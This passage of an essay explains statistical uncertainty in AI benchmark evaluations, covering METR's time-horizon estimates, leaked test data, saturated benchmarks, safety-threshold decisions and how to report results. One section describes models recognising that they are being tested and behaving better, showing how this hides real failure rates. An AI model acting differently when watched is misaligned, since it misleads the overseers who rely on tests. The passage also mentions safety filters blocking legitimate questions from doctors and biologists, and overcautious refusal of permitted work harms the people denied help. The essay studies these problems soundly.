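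Official guidance has begun to appear. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Another NIST publication, announced in *New Report*, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different kinds of performance and misjudge the uncertainty. A score of 80% on 500 questions is an exact measure of how the model did on those questions but only an estimate of how it would do on similar ones. NIST tested statistical models for making such estimates, using 22 language models and three benchmarks.

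NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, has also published best practices, but they do not cover how to interpret results. People who must act on a score will therefore find more official guidance on calculating its uncertainty interval than on deciding what to do when that interval spans a threshold.

### Twelve hours, or 5 to 66

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. Skilled people attempt software tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results:

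chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work by itself.

In early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, wrote "I don't take the specific number literally", because the test had few very long tasks and people had often guessed how long those would take.

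Other readers drew broader conclusions from METR's chart of these figures. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who took it as proof that machines with general human ability were close, safety campaigners who took it as evidence of coming disaster, and chief executives who changed their companies' strategies. None of these conclusions follows from a test of software tasks. The writer Derek Thompson quoted Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph". People close to the measurement were more doubtful than those further away, which resembles the certainty trough that Donald MacKenzie found in missile guidance.

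METR's interval mainly allows for the choice of tasks, by recalculating the result with many random selections of them. It leaves out other uncertainties, which METR (2026) examined in March after correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to a quarter. These changes to the analysis all lower the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
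| None | 12 hours |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 25% to 40% lower, very roughly |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row seems absurd, because a better performance gets a lower score. Under the curve's assumptions, a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Opus 4.6 failed a few, which made the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length, where there are hardly any tasks to check the estimate against.

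METR's published interval was wide enough to include all these results. But most of the reasonable alternatives lowered the estimate, which suggests that 12 hours was too high, not just uncertain.

Human completion times are a large source of error. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for random error in the times widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

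The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Just as a luggage scale that reads 10% high can still show how fast a bag is gaining weight, METR's trend is better established than any single point on it. But equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

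In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that the chart ended that month with an early version of Claude Mythos. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

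An evaluation may publish its interval without the evidence behind it. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, led with the doubling and gave the interval further down. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR had unusually close access to Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company had a reasonable motive, which was to avoid helping other developers, but outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the range.

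### Errors that no interval shows

A confidence interval accounts for the chance involved in drawing these questions rather than others of the same kind. If all the questions share a fault, adding more of them narrows the interval without correcting the error the fault causes.

The test may measure something other than what the reader cares about. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes giving six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

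Leaked answers raise scores. Suppose a model would get 80% of 500 questions right, but 50 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If it gets all 50 right and 80% of the others, it will score 82%, and those two extra points equal the whole lead in the earlier example. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. Without the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspected that a handful of tasks happened to suit the model, so a leak is not the only possible explanation for such a gap.

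In July 2026, NIST began a programme that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hidden questions are harder to leak, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

A benchmark can also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. At 100% the standard error formula gives zero, but a model that got all of 100 questions right could still fail up to 3% of such questions, by the same rule of three that applied to goal-line technology. A larger problem is that the benchmark cannot distinguish between two models with perfect scores, though they may differ greatly on harder tasks.

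Fitting a curve to benchmark results can produce an almost arbitrary number. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an attempt to measure how long a task GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model had reached the top of ten of the benchmarks, and the first estimate was 150 minutes. The analysis then added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that the model would fail them all. The estimate dropped to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour, which does not include the first estimate.

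Unlike a ball tracked by cameras, an AI model might behave better if it notices that it is being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed this, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous model.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real sessions, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in them. In 1,000 test sessions, testers would see one failure on average instead of ten, and about 37% of the time they would see none. If they saw none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 1%. Running 10,000 sessions would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

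OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's tests and risks. It added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the evidence that the model recognised tests. The warning is fair, but like the "health warning" that Collins and Evans proposed for Hawk-Eye, it does not indicate how large the error might be.

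### Lines that nobody can paint

Several leading AI developers have safety frameworks describing abilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle with ordinary precautions. One example is giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. These capability thresholds are like the lines on a court, except that nobody can say exactly where "significant help" begins, so the developer has to choose tests and scores to stand in for the threshold.

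Suppose a developer decides that a model crosses a threshold if it would score at least 70% on a certain kind of question. The model scores 62% on a test of 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval is 9.5 points either way, so it reaches 71.5%, and the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. If the model scored 62% on 500 questions, the interval would reach only 66.3%, and the developer could rule it out, at least as far as random error is concerned.

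A rule that required proof of danger would instead treat doubt as a reason not to add safeguards. A score of 74% on the same 100 questions would not trigger them, because the interval goes down to 65.4%, although the model would be over the line about 82% of the time. A short test leaves a lot of doubt, as the ITF's ten or so close bounces did for the hardest tennis calls, so more results depend on the default. A developer who wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to test thoroughly if the default is caution, and as little as possible if the default is to carry on.

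In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added these as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model had crossed its threshold for requiring them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if later tests showed that they were unnecessary.

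For a developer who thinks that missing a dangerous model is 20 times worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one, the threshold for acting is 5%, the same as for a single AI verdict. The model that scored 62% on 100 questions has almost exactly a 5% chance of a true score of 70% or higher, assuming normally distributed errors and no other evidence. OpenAI also errs towards caution in some of its tests by counting a refusal to answer as a success. This deliberately overstates what the model can do, in case somebody finds a way round the refusal.

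Under this approach, extra filters sometimes block legitimate questions from doctors or biologists. It can also mislead people who hear only that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. They may assume that Anthropic found the model dangerous, just as cricket viewers mistake the umpire's call zone for the machine's margin of error.

A more serious objection is that "cannot rule out" could eventually apply to every new model. Once models score near full marks on the available tests, their scores cannot show that they are below a threshold, and the rule no longer distinguishes between them. This is tolerable while the default response is an affordable filter. At a higher threshold, the default might be to delay the release, which would cost the developer a great deal of money. The developer usually decides for itself whether it has ruled out the danger, and the cost would put it under pressure to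 set a more lenient threshold or to rely on expert opinion instead of a score. Outside testers could resist that pressure only if they could see the evidence and publish enough of it for others to follow their reasoning.

### A paragraph for the person who decides

An executive or regulator who has to approve a release needs more than a score, but may read only one paragraph. That paragraph should give the result as a best estimate with a numerical range, a format that reduced trust only slightly in the experiments on news statistics. It should also list the conditions the testers left out, how far the result is from the threshold, and what happens if the evidence is unclear. The developer needs to set the rule for unclear evidence before the test, because afterwards it will know which rule suits it.

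For an imaginary model with the same 70% threshold, the paragraph might read:

> The model answered 62% of 500 questions on laboratory methods correctly, and the likely range is 56% to 68% after allowing for related questions. This range is below 70%, the score at which we add safeguards, but we did not test the model with web search, which added about 5 points to the previous model's score. A similar gain would raise the top of the range to 73%. In one session in ten, the model remarked that it might be in a test, and we do not know how this affected the score. We are adding the safeguards because our rule requires them unless we can rule out a score of 70%, and we cannot.

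The 5-point figure for web search is the least reliable here because it comes from a different model. A product manager who thought the safeguards were unnecessary could ask the testers to repeat the 500 questions with web search on.
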